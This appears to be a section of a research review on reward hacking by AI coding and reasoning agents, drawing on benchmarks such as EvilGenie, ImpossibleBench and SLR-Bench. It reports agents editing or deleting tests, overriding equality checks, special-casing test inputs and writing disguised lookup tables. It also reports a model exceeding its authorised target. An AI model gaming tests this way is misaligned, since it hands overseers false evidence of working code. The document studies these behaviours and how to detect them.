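The appendix examines Claude's C Compiler, a program of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers tested it on the GCC torture suite, and it passes all of the suite's more than 900 C programs. SpecBench's visible tests played no part in its development, so the compiler cannot have been fitted to them. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. AIDE agents working on the same task had a median gap of 55 points.

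Almost all of the compiler's failures came from accepting invalid C. Of the 299 hidden tests, 61 contain errors that a compiler should reject, such as a function call with too many arguments or a variable defined twice in the same scope, but this compiler accepted most of them. The torture suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so it would not have revealed the problem.

Also, 150 of the hidden tests come from the torture suite, so they were not new to this compiler. If it passed all 150, as seems likely from its record, it passed about 99 of the other 149, or 66%. Its gap on the new tests would then be about 31 points.

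Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence that reward hacking also affects human-supervised work, because the compiler fits its own test suite and misses part of the C language. A simpler description is that the developers' tests didn't cover that part of the language. Either way, a working compiler that nobody had fitted to the visible tests still has a substantial gap, so a gap of that size is weak evidence that an agent gamed the tests.

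#### An earlier study of making programs faster

Another appendix reprints an earlier version of the work, in which agents had to improve existing programs. A run counted as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private score did not. On 43 tasks from KernelBench, the public score was the speed of a single component, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. In these tasks, 73.8% of cases counted as reward hacking. This rate probably includes legitimate improvements, because a component can become faster without measurably speeding up training.

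Ten problems from ALE-Bench come closer to testing for overfitting on examples. The public score used a limited set of test cases, and the private score used the full hidden suite. The rate was 46.8%.

The researchers also had agents review their own history for signs of reward hacking. When agents did this after every improvement in the public score, the reward hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

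### EvilGenie: when cheating is easy

Gabor and colleagues measured cheating more directly by giving agents every opportunity to cheat and then examining the programs they wrote. Their benchmark, EvilGenie, uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The agent has ten minutes to work in a folder that contains the problem, a file for its solution, the test cases with their expected answers and the script that runs them, all of which it can read and edit. The researchers withheld a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent.

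Besides hardcoded answers and heuristic solutions, they recorded changes to the test files. They counted edits as reward hacking but put deletions in a milder category. Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed, apparently because training had taught it to clean up temporary files.

Gabor and colleagues report results separately for nine problems they call ambiguous, because the tests for these problems either reject some correct answers or break the problems' own rules.

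| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine solution that works | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Genuine attempt that fails | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hardcoded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Edited test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Hardcoded answers on ambiguous problems | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

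All rows except the last cover the 145 well-posed problems, so 0.7% is one problem. Agents hardcoded far more often on the ambiguous problems, some of which are almost impossible to pass any other way.

In a second experiment, ten models worked in the same agent framework. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had by far the highest rate of reward hacking on well-posed problems, and Anthropic's later reasoning models had lower rates. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time across all developers. They note that newer models solve more of this fixed set of problems, so these models may now cheat on harder tasks instead.

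#### Why reading the code caught more

Gabor and colleagues compared the hidden tests with language models that read and classified each program. On the well-posed problems, nine programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Four of these were legitimate but too slow or missed an edge case, two contained hardcoded answers, and three were heuristic solutions. The three agents produced five cases of reward hacking and 31 heuristic solutions in total, so the hidden tests flagged only 5 of these 36 programs.

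Most of the others failed the visible tests too. Claude Code, for instance, hardcoded only some of the tests in each of its three cases, and 24 of its 30 heuristic solutions failed a visible test. These programs count as attempts to cheat, but they did not receive an undeserved pass. The serious misses for a judge are three heuristic solutions by Claude Code that passed every visible and hidden test.

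The hidden tests came from the same suite as the visible ones, so a rule that exploited the typical inputs in that suite could pass both. There were also few hidden tests, and a program that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes ten random tests about 60% of the time.

The evidence for the code readers is encouraging but limited. On well-posed problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate program and had no known misses. But people mainly reviewed programs that some detector had already flagged, so a hack that escaped every detector could have gone unnoticed. The 308 Codex and Claude Code submissions used to compare the readers included only 12 confirmed positives, and the programs were short. A reader that is given only the final solution can't detect an edited test file. In the one case where Gemini edited a test file, its final solution was correct, and a check for changed files revealed the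 edit.

### Tests that contradict the specification

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) instead make honest success impossible by changing the tests of existing tasks to contradict the specification. In their illustration, the task is to write a prime checker, and the changed test requires the program to report that 7 is not prime. Every program that meets the specification fails this test, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification or changing the tests. This removes the need to judge whether a failure on hidden tests was an honest mistake.

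The benchmark has two versions of each task. The *one-off* version changes the expected answer in a single test to a wrong one. The *conflicting* version keeps the correct test and adds another that requires a different answer to the same input. A lookup table can pass the one-off version by storing the wrong answer for that test's input, but it can't pass the conflicting version because it always returns the same answer for the same input. To pass both conflicting tests, the agent has to cheat in another way.

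Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes for 103 LiveCodeBench problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers dropped every changed test that the official fix or an empty patch could pass. They had no standard solutions for the LiveCodeBench problems, so a few of the changed problems might still be solvable.

The agents could see and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times with feedback on failed tests. They passed in four ways:

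- *Editing the tests.* Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a requirement in a test for the scikit-learn library, although the prompt forbade any changes to the tests.
- *Redefining equality.* GPT-5 wrapped an error code in an object that counted as equal to any text, so two tests that demanded different codes both passed.
- *Keeping a record.* Sonnet 3.7 counted the calls to a function and returned a different database name on the second call.
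- *Special-casing.* GPT-4.1 checked for the exact attribute name used in a test and returned the text the test expected.

Of the four methods, only special-casing resembles a lookup table. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each method in more than 14% of their passes, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly used special-casing. The overall pass rate is therefore a poor measure of memorisation, particularly for Claude models.

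#### Why one model can score 1% or 92%

GPT-5's rates depended heavily on the tasks and instructions. The strict prompt included instructions to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to shape the code to pass the tests. The loose prompts mainly contained instructions to implement the specification and leave the tests unchanged.

| Tasks | Instructions | Impossible tasks passed by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
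| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Loose | 92% |
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Loose | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict, with an option to hand the task to a human | 9% |

The loosest prompt also told the model to "pass all tests", so a model that cheated was following part of its instructions. That phrase can't fully explain the cheating, because GPT-5 and o3 also passed more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks with a prompt that omitted it.

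The option to hand over the task reduced o3's cheating rate from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but also lowered performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, so it was especially effective for Opus 4.1, but it still allowed special-casing. Allowing several submissions raised the models' average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and their average cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

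The agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent needs to understand a codebase even to find a shortcut. The result is consistent with the idea that models cheat when honest attempts fail, because honest attempts always fail in this benchmark.

#### What a pass proves

A pass proves that the agent broke the specification or changed the tests, but not that it meant to cheat. In one task, the agent had to make Django's database code use a new option name instead of an outdated one. The altered test required the outdated option to take priority when both were present. Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility, so it could have sincerely misunderstood the task. Gabor and colleagues object that correcting a faulty test is arguably desirable, even if the instructions forbid it.

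The rates also apply to tests that no honest solution can pass, which are rarer in ordinary work. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but hardcoded answers on only 0.7% of EvilGenie's well-posed problems. The two figures also come from different kinds of programming.

Because every pass is a known violation, ImpossibleBench can also measure what share of violations a code reader detects. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 detected 86% to 89% of the violations on LiveCodeBench problems. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 detected 42% to 50% and Opus 4 detected 57% to 65%. The good results for code readers in EvilGenie may therefore not extend to large codebases.

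### Attempted cheating on very long tasks

Agents may also try and fail to cheat on long tasks. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 projects that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, such as building a C compiler or a clone of the chat program Slack. Most projects have visible tests for development and stricter hidden checks for the final score. Each of 13 combinations of agent and model attempted every project five times, for 1,300 attempts in total.

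A language model then read the record of each attempt and gave it a suspicion score. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent took at least one step towards a bypass, such as probing the judge or reading a solution file. In 10.2%, or 132 attempts, the submission itself contained a clear bypass, and none of these passed. Across 200 attempts per model, the share of submissions with a bypass was 26.0% for GPT-5.5, 22.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

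Desai and colleagues call these rates lower bounds because the audit can find only cheating that leaves a trace. It would miss an agent that fitted its program to the visible tests. The hidden checks stopped every bypass the audit identified, hence the zero, but an undetected bypass could still have passed.

### Developers' own figures

Developers sometimes report special-casing in a *system card*, a document that describes how they tested a new model. In the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, Anthropic wrote that the model occasionally wrote code that returned the expected test values instead of solving the general problem, and sometimes changed the tests. This usually happened after several general solutions had failed, and the model often labelled the special case in a comment. Anthropic traced the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing did not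 reveal it because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in training transcripts. Anthropic reduced the behaviour before release but did not report a rate.

The next card, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, distinguished *hard-coding* from *special-casing*. According to definitions quoted in a Zulip Chat Archive (2025) discussion, hard-coding means writing solutions that directly output the expected values, and special-casing means writing "insufficiently general solutions" to pass tests. The definition of special-casing is broad enough to include many of EvilGenie's heuristic solutions. The card also reported results on impossible tasks in Claude Code, but the figures were wrong, and Anthropic (2025) corrected them that September.

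Gabor and colleagues cite two other measurements by Anthropic, on coding tasks that are prone to reward hacking. For Claude Sonnet 4, hidden tests indicated a reward hacking rate of 5%, while a classifier flagged 14% of attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, both methods gave 1%. They could not tell whether the 5% was a share of all attempts or only of those that passed the visible tests, and they note that Anthropic published no data on the classifier's accuracy.

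Anthropic measured how often three models released in the first half of 2026 hacked on impossible coding tasks, with and without a prompt that discouraged hacking. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the rates for that model and Opus 4.6. The technology site All Things How gives the rates for Opus 4.7.

| Model | No added prompt | Prompt against hacking |
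|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.6 by default but much less often when the prompt told it not to cheat, so the main improvement was in following that instruction. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, so each condition may have had as few as 40 attempts. In that case, the difference between 45% and 37.5% is only three attempts, too few to conclude that Mythos Preview cheats less than the other two models by default.

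The results for Opus 4.7 also show why rates from different evaluation designs are not comparable. The model cheated on 45% of Anthropic's impossible tasks, but submitted a detectable bypass in only one of its 200 attempts in *SWE-Marathon*. The *SWE-Marathon* projects are very hard but can be solved honestly, and the two evaluations counted different behaviour.

OpenAI reported a related measurement in September 2026, when it announced GPT-6 Astra. On difficult or impossible tasks, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. A model can write a lookup table in its own solution file without going beyond its authorised target, so Astra's result is weak evidence of how often it special-cases tests.

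## Rule-learning tasks: listing the labels instead of finding the rule

When a program fails hidden tests, it is often hard to tell whether it stores answers or contains a bug. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler kind of task in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. The output is a short logical rule, and an automatic test can recognise a stored list of answers. They found such lists in the answers of several reasoning models. In a training experiment, the lists appeared with a weak judge but not with a stricter one.

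### Eastbound and westbound trains

The tasks come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. Each task lists the cars of several trains, with properties such as colour, length and wall type, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a rule that is true of every eastbound train and false of every westbound one. The rule must be in Prolog, a logic programming language, and the prompt includes an instruction to find the shortest rule that works.

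A program generates each task by choosing a hidden rule, then drawing random trains and labelling them by that rule until it has the same number with each label. The 1,000 test tasks span 20 levels of difficulty, from two trains and a rule with one condition at level 1 to 32 trains and a rule with five conditions at level 20.

Helff and colleagues illustrate the problem with two trains. The eastbound train (train0) has a red car (car0), and the westbound train (train1) has a blue car (car1). Each of the following outputs labels both trains correctly.

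| Output | In Prolog | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine rule | `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).` | A train is eastbound if it has a red car |
| Plain list | `eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).` | train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound |
| Disguised list | `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0).` | A train is eastbound if it has car0 |

The disguised list is a small version of one that GPT-5 wrote for a larger task. Under GPT-5's rule, a train was eastbound if it had any of several cars listed by name.

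To score an output, the judge adds it to the facts about the trains and asks Prolog whether each train is eastbound. Prolog treats anything it cannot derive as false. With each of the three outputs, Prolog can derive that train0 is eastbound but not that train1 is, so the judge accepts all three.

Checking only the labels is reasonable because a correct rule can list its conditions in any order and use any variable names. A judge that compared the text of an answer with the hidden rule would reject many correct answers.

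Checking the format as well would help only a little against the lists. The prompt requires a rule of the form "a train is eastbound if ...", so a judge could reject the plain list for having the wrong form. But the disguised list would pass this check, because it has the right form and uses only the permitted properties.

### Renaming the trains and cars

*Isomorphic perturbation testing* detects both kinds of list by changing the names:

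1. The model writes one rule for the original task.
2. The judge runs the rule on the original trains.
3. The judge gives every train and car a new name, but keeps the labels and all attributes, such as colour and length. In the example, train0 and car0 become t1 and c1, and train1 and car1 become t2 and c2.
4. The judge runs the same rule on the renamed trains. The model doesn't see them and gets no second attempt.

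A *shortcut* is a rule that passes before renaming and fails afterwards. The genuine rule passes both times, because t1 still has a red car. The plain list fails because it mentions train0, and no train now has that name. The disguised list fails because no car is now called car0.

Renaming should not affect a rule that mentions no train or car by name, so the test should not flag genuine rules. It counts as shortcuts both a complete list and a mostly genuine rule with one exception, such as "has a red car, or is train7".

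The test needs only the model's output, so it also works on models whose weights and reasoning are secret. The benchmark's dataset includes both judges. *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, a public tool from the same research group, AIML-TUDA, runs both judges on any rule a user enters.

### How often models listed the labels

Each model attempted each of the 1,000 tasks once. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano are smaller versions of GPT-5. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

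| Model | Trained with RLVR, according to Helff and colleagues | Solved after renaming | Shortcuts per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 81.8% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumed | 79.5% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumed | 67.8% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumed | 54.8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumed | 47.0% | 368 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | Yes | 38.5% | 13 |
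| Olmo-3 32B | Yes | 45.0% | 0 |
| Olmo-3 7B | Yes | 11.5% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 (3B, 8B and 14B) | No | 33.8% to 47.0% | 0 each |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 chat | Presumed not | 27.5% to 59.8% | 0 each |

The text gives 84 for GPT-5 mini at high effort, but the detailed counts add up to 83.

Shortcuts can change how models rank. If a judge checked only labels, GPT-5 nano would score 83.8% and GPT-5 82.2%, so the smallest model would rank above the largest. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, GPT-5 nano found a rule that still worked after renaming only 3% of the time and wrote a shortcut 74% of the time.

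Only about 40 of the roughly 500 shortcuts came from the easier half of the tasks. Helff and colleagues conclude that models turn to shortcuts as the rule becomes harder to find. But much of the increase occurs because models fail more often on harder tasks and so have more occasions to list the labels. Among the tasks GPT-5 nano failed, it wrote a shortcut on about 57% in the second-easiest quarter, 67% in the next and 76% in the hardest. When it failed, it was therefore more likely to list labels on harder tasks, but this likelihood grew much more slowly than the raw number of shortcuts.

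They also conclude that more reasoning leads to more shortcuts, because GPT-5 mini's shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 83 as its reasoning effort increased. Later results from the same group don't support this as a general rule. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* covers 56 combinations of model and effort on the same 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 nano wrote 70 shortcuts at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote 4, 57 and 11 at the same levels.

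GPT-OSS probably wrote fewer shortcuts at high effort because it solved more tasks, 67.5% compared with 55% at medium effort. GPT-5 nano's small decline may have happened because the share of its outputs that were valid Prolog fell from 99% to 85%, and an invalid output cannot count as a shortcut.

#### Did the models mean to cheat?

Helff and colleagues suggest that the disguised lists may result from pressure in training to conceal the exploit. But the disguise is weak evidence of concealment, because the prompt requires the form "a train is eastbound if ...", and a model that lists the labels in this form will produce a disguised list.

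The models also got no feedback during the evaluation, so they could not have learned from it that the judge checked only labels. They may have picked up the habit of listing labels in earlier training. They may also have failed to find a rule and submitted the best answer they had, which does meet the literal requirement that it be true for the eastbound trains and false for the others. The test can't show which explanation is right, and Helff and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reveal whether a model reasons explicitly about the shortcut.

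### Is RLVR the cause?

Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR. The comparison between models supports this only weakly, partly because OpenAI does not publish enough about its training for outsiders to check which of its models were trained with RLVR.

RLVR alone does not always produce shortcuts. The training of the Olmo models is public, and Olmo-3 7B and 32B both went through RLVR but wrote no shortcuts. Olmo-3.1 32B had the same kind of training for longer and wrote 13. This fits the idea that models discover shortcuts after enough training, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the one with more training also solved fewer tasks.

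The Ministral models matter to the comparison because they are the only ones that Helff and colleagues classify as reasoning models without RLVR. This classification appears to be wrong. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the developer's own report, the reasoning versions went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual tasks, following the recipe in *Magistral* (2025). That recipe is RLVR, because it uses a rule-based checker to score mathematics answers and runs programs on 20 randomly selected tests.

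The instruction-following versions of Ministral were not trained with RLVR, but they are not reasoning models. So whichever versions Helff and colleagues tested, the comparison includes no reasoning model trained without RLVR, and it cannot separate the effect of RLVR from the effect of being a reasoning model.

Another reason Ministral's zeros are weak evidence is that when the 14B model failed, it usually produced nothing the judge could run. Only 50% of its outputs were valid Prolog, and it solved 47% of the tasks.

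The larger leaderboard gives more reason to doubt that RLVR in general fully explains the shortcuts. Of the 56 combinations, 30 had no shortcuts, including reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.7. Gemini 3 Flash solved 80.8% of the tasks, almost as many as GPT-5, and wrote no shortcuts. OpenAI's models wrote 1,111 of the leaderboard's 1,143 shortcuts (97%).

The behaviour therefore seems more likely to come from how OpenAI trained some of its models than from RLVR itself. OpenAI may have trained those models on tasks whose judges accepted lists of labels, but it has not published the information needed to check this. The newer GPT-5.4 mini used no shortcuts, so the behaviour is not common to all of OpenAI's reasoning models either.

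### One model and two judges

A controlled training experiment gives much better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a pre-RLVR version of Olmo-3 7B on SLR-Bench. Both copies went through Olmo's standard RLVR procedure for about 500 steps, which took about 48 hours on 64 GPUs. They differed only in the judge, which based one copy's reward on the original labels and the other's on the renamed task.

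The researchers measured both rewards throughout each run, on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the run with the label judge, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The reward for correct labels then kept rising while the reward after renaming levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. If each output earned either 10 points or none, about 35% of outputs were shortcuts by then.

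In the run with the renaming judge, the difference stayed close to zero. Both copies went through RLVR, which suggests that the judge caused the lists. The experiment also shows that a model can behave well for hundreds of steps before exploiting a weakness that was there from the beginning, so a short trial run could have missed the problem.

The experiment used one small model and one kind of task, with a single run for each judge, so it is uncertain when shortcuts would appear in other models or how common they would become. The 3.5-point difference is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

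### Listing trains by their attributes

The small difference in the second run shows that the model did not learn to list names, but it still may not have learned the hidden rules, because some lists still work after renaming. Helff and colleagues do not discuss such lists, but their existence follows from the definition of the test.

Suppose the hidden rule is "has a red car" and the task contains these four trains, with one car each:

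| Train | Its car | Label |
|---|---|---|
| train0 | Red, short, full wall | Eastbound |
| train1 | Red, long, railing | Eastbound |
| train2 | Blue, short, railing | Westbound |
| train3 | Green, long, full wall | Westbound |

A model could write: "A train is eastbound if it has a car that is red and short with a full wall, or a car that is red and long with a railing." This is a lookup table that stores a description of each eastbound train instead of its name. It labels all four trains correctly, even after renaming, because their attributes stay the same. But it mislabels a new train that has a short red car with a railing.

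Every task that has a genuine rule also has a list of this kind. A rule that uses only attributes must give the same label to any two trains with identical descriptions. If such a rule separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones, no eastbound train shares a description with a westbound one, so a list of complete descriptions of the eastbound trains separates them too. A model that can't find the rule can therefore still get full reward from the renaming judge, but it has to write a longer answer.

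Renaming can also fail if the new names are predictable. AIML-TUDA gives the example of train0 becoming iso_t0. If a judge always used this pattern, a model could list both names for each eastbound train and pass before and after renaming. A judge used in training should therefore choose the names at random.

#### Testing the rule on new trains

Testing on new trains would expose an answer that only lists attributes. The program that generates SLR-Bench tasks could supply these trains, because it already draws random trains and labels them by the hidden rule. At level 1, a car has one of five colours, one of two lengths and one of two wall types, so there are four kinds of red car. The list in the example covers two of the four. If all four are equally common among new eastbound trains, the list labels each of these trains correctly with probability 1/2, and all of ten such trains correctly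 with probability 1/1,024.

However, testing on new trains can also make the judge reject honest answers. In the original two-train example, "has a red car" and "has no blue car" are both sensible guesses that fit, but they disagree on a train whose only car is green. If the hidden rule is "has a red car", a judge that tests on that train will reject the other guess, although nothing in the task ruled it out. The two visible trains are therefore not a teaching set for the hidden rule, even among short and natural rules.

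The renaming judge avoids this problem because it accepts every rule about attributes that fits the visible trains. For the same reason, the "solved after renaming" percentages may include lists of attributes, as well as honest guesses that fail on other trains, so they should not be read as the share of hidden rules that the models found. A fairer test on new trains would first need enough visible trains to rule out the plausible alternative rules.

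### Beyond trains

Helff and colleagues tested only tasks about classifying trains, and they call extending the work to other kinds of reasoning an open question. SLR-Bench also has 500 tasks about classifying houses, and the same test should be easy to apply to them. The leaderboard adds results for more models, but it comes from the same research group and uses the same tasks, so it is not an independent replication.

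Renaming the trains works as a test because a train's name doesn't affect its direction. The prime checker has no direct equivalent, since replacing 7 with another number changes the question. Some programs do allow a similar test. A program that adds up a list of numbers should return the same total when the list is reordered, while a lookup table that stores only the original lists would fail.

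*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a related shortcut in science questions, where models guess an answer and check whether it fits instead of deriving it. Since the final answer is right, neither new names nor hidden examples would reveal the shortcut in that answer, and a judge would have to examine the reasoning. The paper conjectures that RLVR encourages this behaviour, because a correct guess earns the full reward and giving up earns nothing. It does not claim to have shown this, and proposes a controlled training experiment as the next step.

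## Training experiments: what a weak test suite teaches a model

Audits show which wrong programs a judge would accept, but not whether training on its rewards makes a model worse. Experiments that trained models against weak judges had mixed results. In the most careful one, a weak test suite rewarded thousands of wrong programs with almost no measurable harm on new tasks. In others, models ended up cheating on nearly every task they passed. The difference may be that the harmless errors each worked on only one task, while the cheating that became more common worked on every task.

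### The same training with two test suites

Rajan's audit of software repair tasks named a missing experiment: train on weak and repaired tests with the same amount of computation. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a version of it on the short Python problems of MBPP. (This is a separate work from the audit of SWE-Gym by Zhang, Xu and colleagues.)

Training used GRPO, a common form of RLVR. The model writes a group of eight programs for each task, and the update makes programs with rewards above the group's average more likely. One set of runs rewarded programs that passed the original MBPP tests, about 3 per task. The other set replaced those tests with the ones added in MBPP+, about 105 per task. Everything else was the same: 250 training tasks, 400 steps, and five random seeds. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and Zhang repeated the experiment with a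 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

All the trained models then attempted 292 new tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+. Both groups were scored on the added tests, which should, if anything, favour the models trained on tests of that kind. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis in advance, and chose 1.5 percentage points as the largest difference that would count as harmless.

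During training, the weak suite rewarded 8.37 percentage points more programs than the larger suite. On the new tasks, the models trained with the larger suite scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained with the weak suite, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. The extra reward therefore reflected almost no extra ability, but training on it did little harm to performance on new tasks.

The small difference is less reassuring because the models learned so little. Both groups improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. Training that barely changes a model can't do it much harm either, so the result is weak evidence about longer or more effective training. Llama's results were also less precise, and its upper bound on the new MBPP tasks alone was above 1.5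 points.

### What the weak suite rewarded

The Qwen runs with the weak suite produced 2,821 false positives by Zhang's definition: programs that passed the original tests and failed an added one. They made up 8.82% of all the programs written in these runs and about 15% of those that earned a reward. (Zhang describes the 8.82% in one place as a share of rewarded programs, but the other figures fit only a share of all programs.)

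Many of these programs were not wrong. Zhang first planned to check a sample of 24 by hand, but 8 of the verdicts turned on faults in the test suites, so Zhang examined all 2,821 instead. Written rules separated wrong programs from failures with other causes, such as:

- *Wrong expected answers.* One task asks for the longest run of capital letters. The added tests took their expected answers from a reference solution with a bug, so 48 of the 102 tests demanded answers that a correct program doesn't give. For "Aaa" they required 0 instead of 1.
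- *Invalid inputs.* A task defined only for whole numbers had three tests that supplied decimal numbers.
- *Questions the task leaves open.* One task asks whether the brackets in an expression are balanced and doesn't mention empty expressions. For 60 of its 81 false positives, the test on an empty expression was the only one they failed.
- *Time limits.* Some programs were correct but too slow for the large inputs in the added tests.

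After these exclusions, 1,342 programs (47.57%) remained verified as wrong. The confidence interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because a few tasks supply many of the programs. The estimate was 68.84% under the first version of the rules and fell as Zhang found more faulty tests. One person made all the final rulings. The shares for the other two models were 45.37% and 62.78%, but Zhang audited the Llama programs least thoroughly.

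The larger suite was therefore stricter, but models trained on it sometimes lost reward for correct programs, which may have cancelled part of its advantage. The experiment compares two imperfect suites. The smaller one mostly errs by accepting incorrect programs, while the larger one makes that error and also rejects correct programs.

#### Predicting where false positives would occur

Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each task. A task's *leakiness* is the share of programs passing its original tests that fail at least one added test. If ten of the 16 programs pass the original tests and four of those ten fail an added test, the task's leakiness is 40%.

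This leakiness score closely predicted which tasks would produce false positives during training. Across 216 tasks with enough data, the rank correlation between leakiness and the share of rewarded programs that were false positives was 0.80, and 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. The correlation was 0.81 for the DeepSeek model and 0.70 for Llama. On the 77 training tasks with measured leakiness above zero, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

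The correlation is strong partly because training changed the model so little that both measurements use the same tests on programs from nearly the same source. It is still useful in practice, because one round of sampling finds most of the trouble. About half of the false positives came from only 18 tasks. But a score of zero doesn't show that a task is free of false positives, since they appeared during training on 74 tasks where the first 16 programs had shown none.

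Training with the weak suite did not reliably do more harm on tasks whose own tests were leaky. On 47 new tasks of this kind, the Qwen models trained with the weak suite did 1.60 points worse than the others. Five tasks accounted for 60% of that gap. Zhang also chose this analysis after seeing the data. The DeepSeek model did 1.39 points better when trained with the weak suite.

### Selecting existing errors

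A weak suite could lead to more wrong programs either because training teaches the model to write wrong programs that pass, or because the suite accepts mistakes the model already makes. Zhang's evidence favours the second explanation.

If the models were learning to exploit the tests, wrong programs should have become a larger share of the programs the tests accepted. For Qwen, the share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for the DeepSeek model. Moya and colleagues showed that correctness falls only if this share rises fast enough. Because it stayed nearly constant, more accepted programs also meant more correct ones.

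The models also wrote these wrong programs before training. Zhang picked 11 tasks that kept producing false positives and collected new programs for them from the untrained models. On 9 of the 11 tasks, among programs that passed the original tests but failed an added one, the typical wrong output was at least as common before training as after. On the largest of these tasks, all 55 programs verified as wrong were different, so the model had not converged on a single trick. A search for signs of deliberate cheating found none.

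GRPO's comparison within each group helps explain the lack of growth. Suppose four of the eight programs for a task pass, three of them correct and one wrong. The average reward is 0.5, so each of the four is 0.5 above it, and the update reinforces the wrong program as much as each correct one. If only two programs pass and both are wrong, the average is 0.25, each is 0.75 above it, and the update reinforces only wrong programs. In the experiments, this second situation occurred in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program. Training therefore reinforced only wrong programs on some tasks, but it usually reinforced them alongside correct ones.

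Zhang ran new 800-step experiments with the DeepSeek and Llama models, using three seeds for each suite, to see whether the share of groups in which every accepted program was wrong would grow with more time. It did not grow for either model. This is good evidence that there was no growth for DeepSeek, but the Llama runs varied so much that they would have missed a total rise of about four points 63% of the time.

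Even 800 steps gave the models little practice on each task. The number of programs in the study implies two tasks per step, so each of the 250 tasks came up about three times in 400 steps and six times in 800. If exploiting a weak test requires learning a specific wrong program for each task, a few updates may not be enough.

### Random and persistent errors

Earlier work suggested that RLVR can tolerate a fairly unreliable judge, but much of it studied random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, Zhang, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed randomly chosen verdicts and found little damage with up to 15% of verdicts wrong. They chose new errors at random in each pass through the tasks, so the same wrong program might earn a reward in one pass but not the next.

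Such errors average out. If the judge reverses each verdict with probability η, a correct program earns 1 − η on average and a wrong one earns η. The difference is

(1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η.

With η = 15%, a correct program earns 0.85 and a wrong one 0.15. The advantage of being correct shrinks from 1 to 0.70, which slows learning, but training still favours correct programs.

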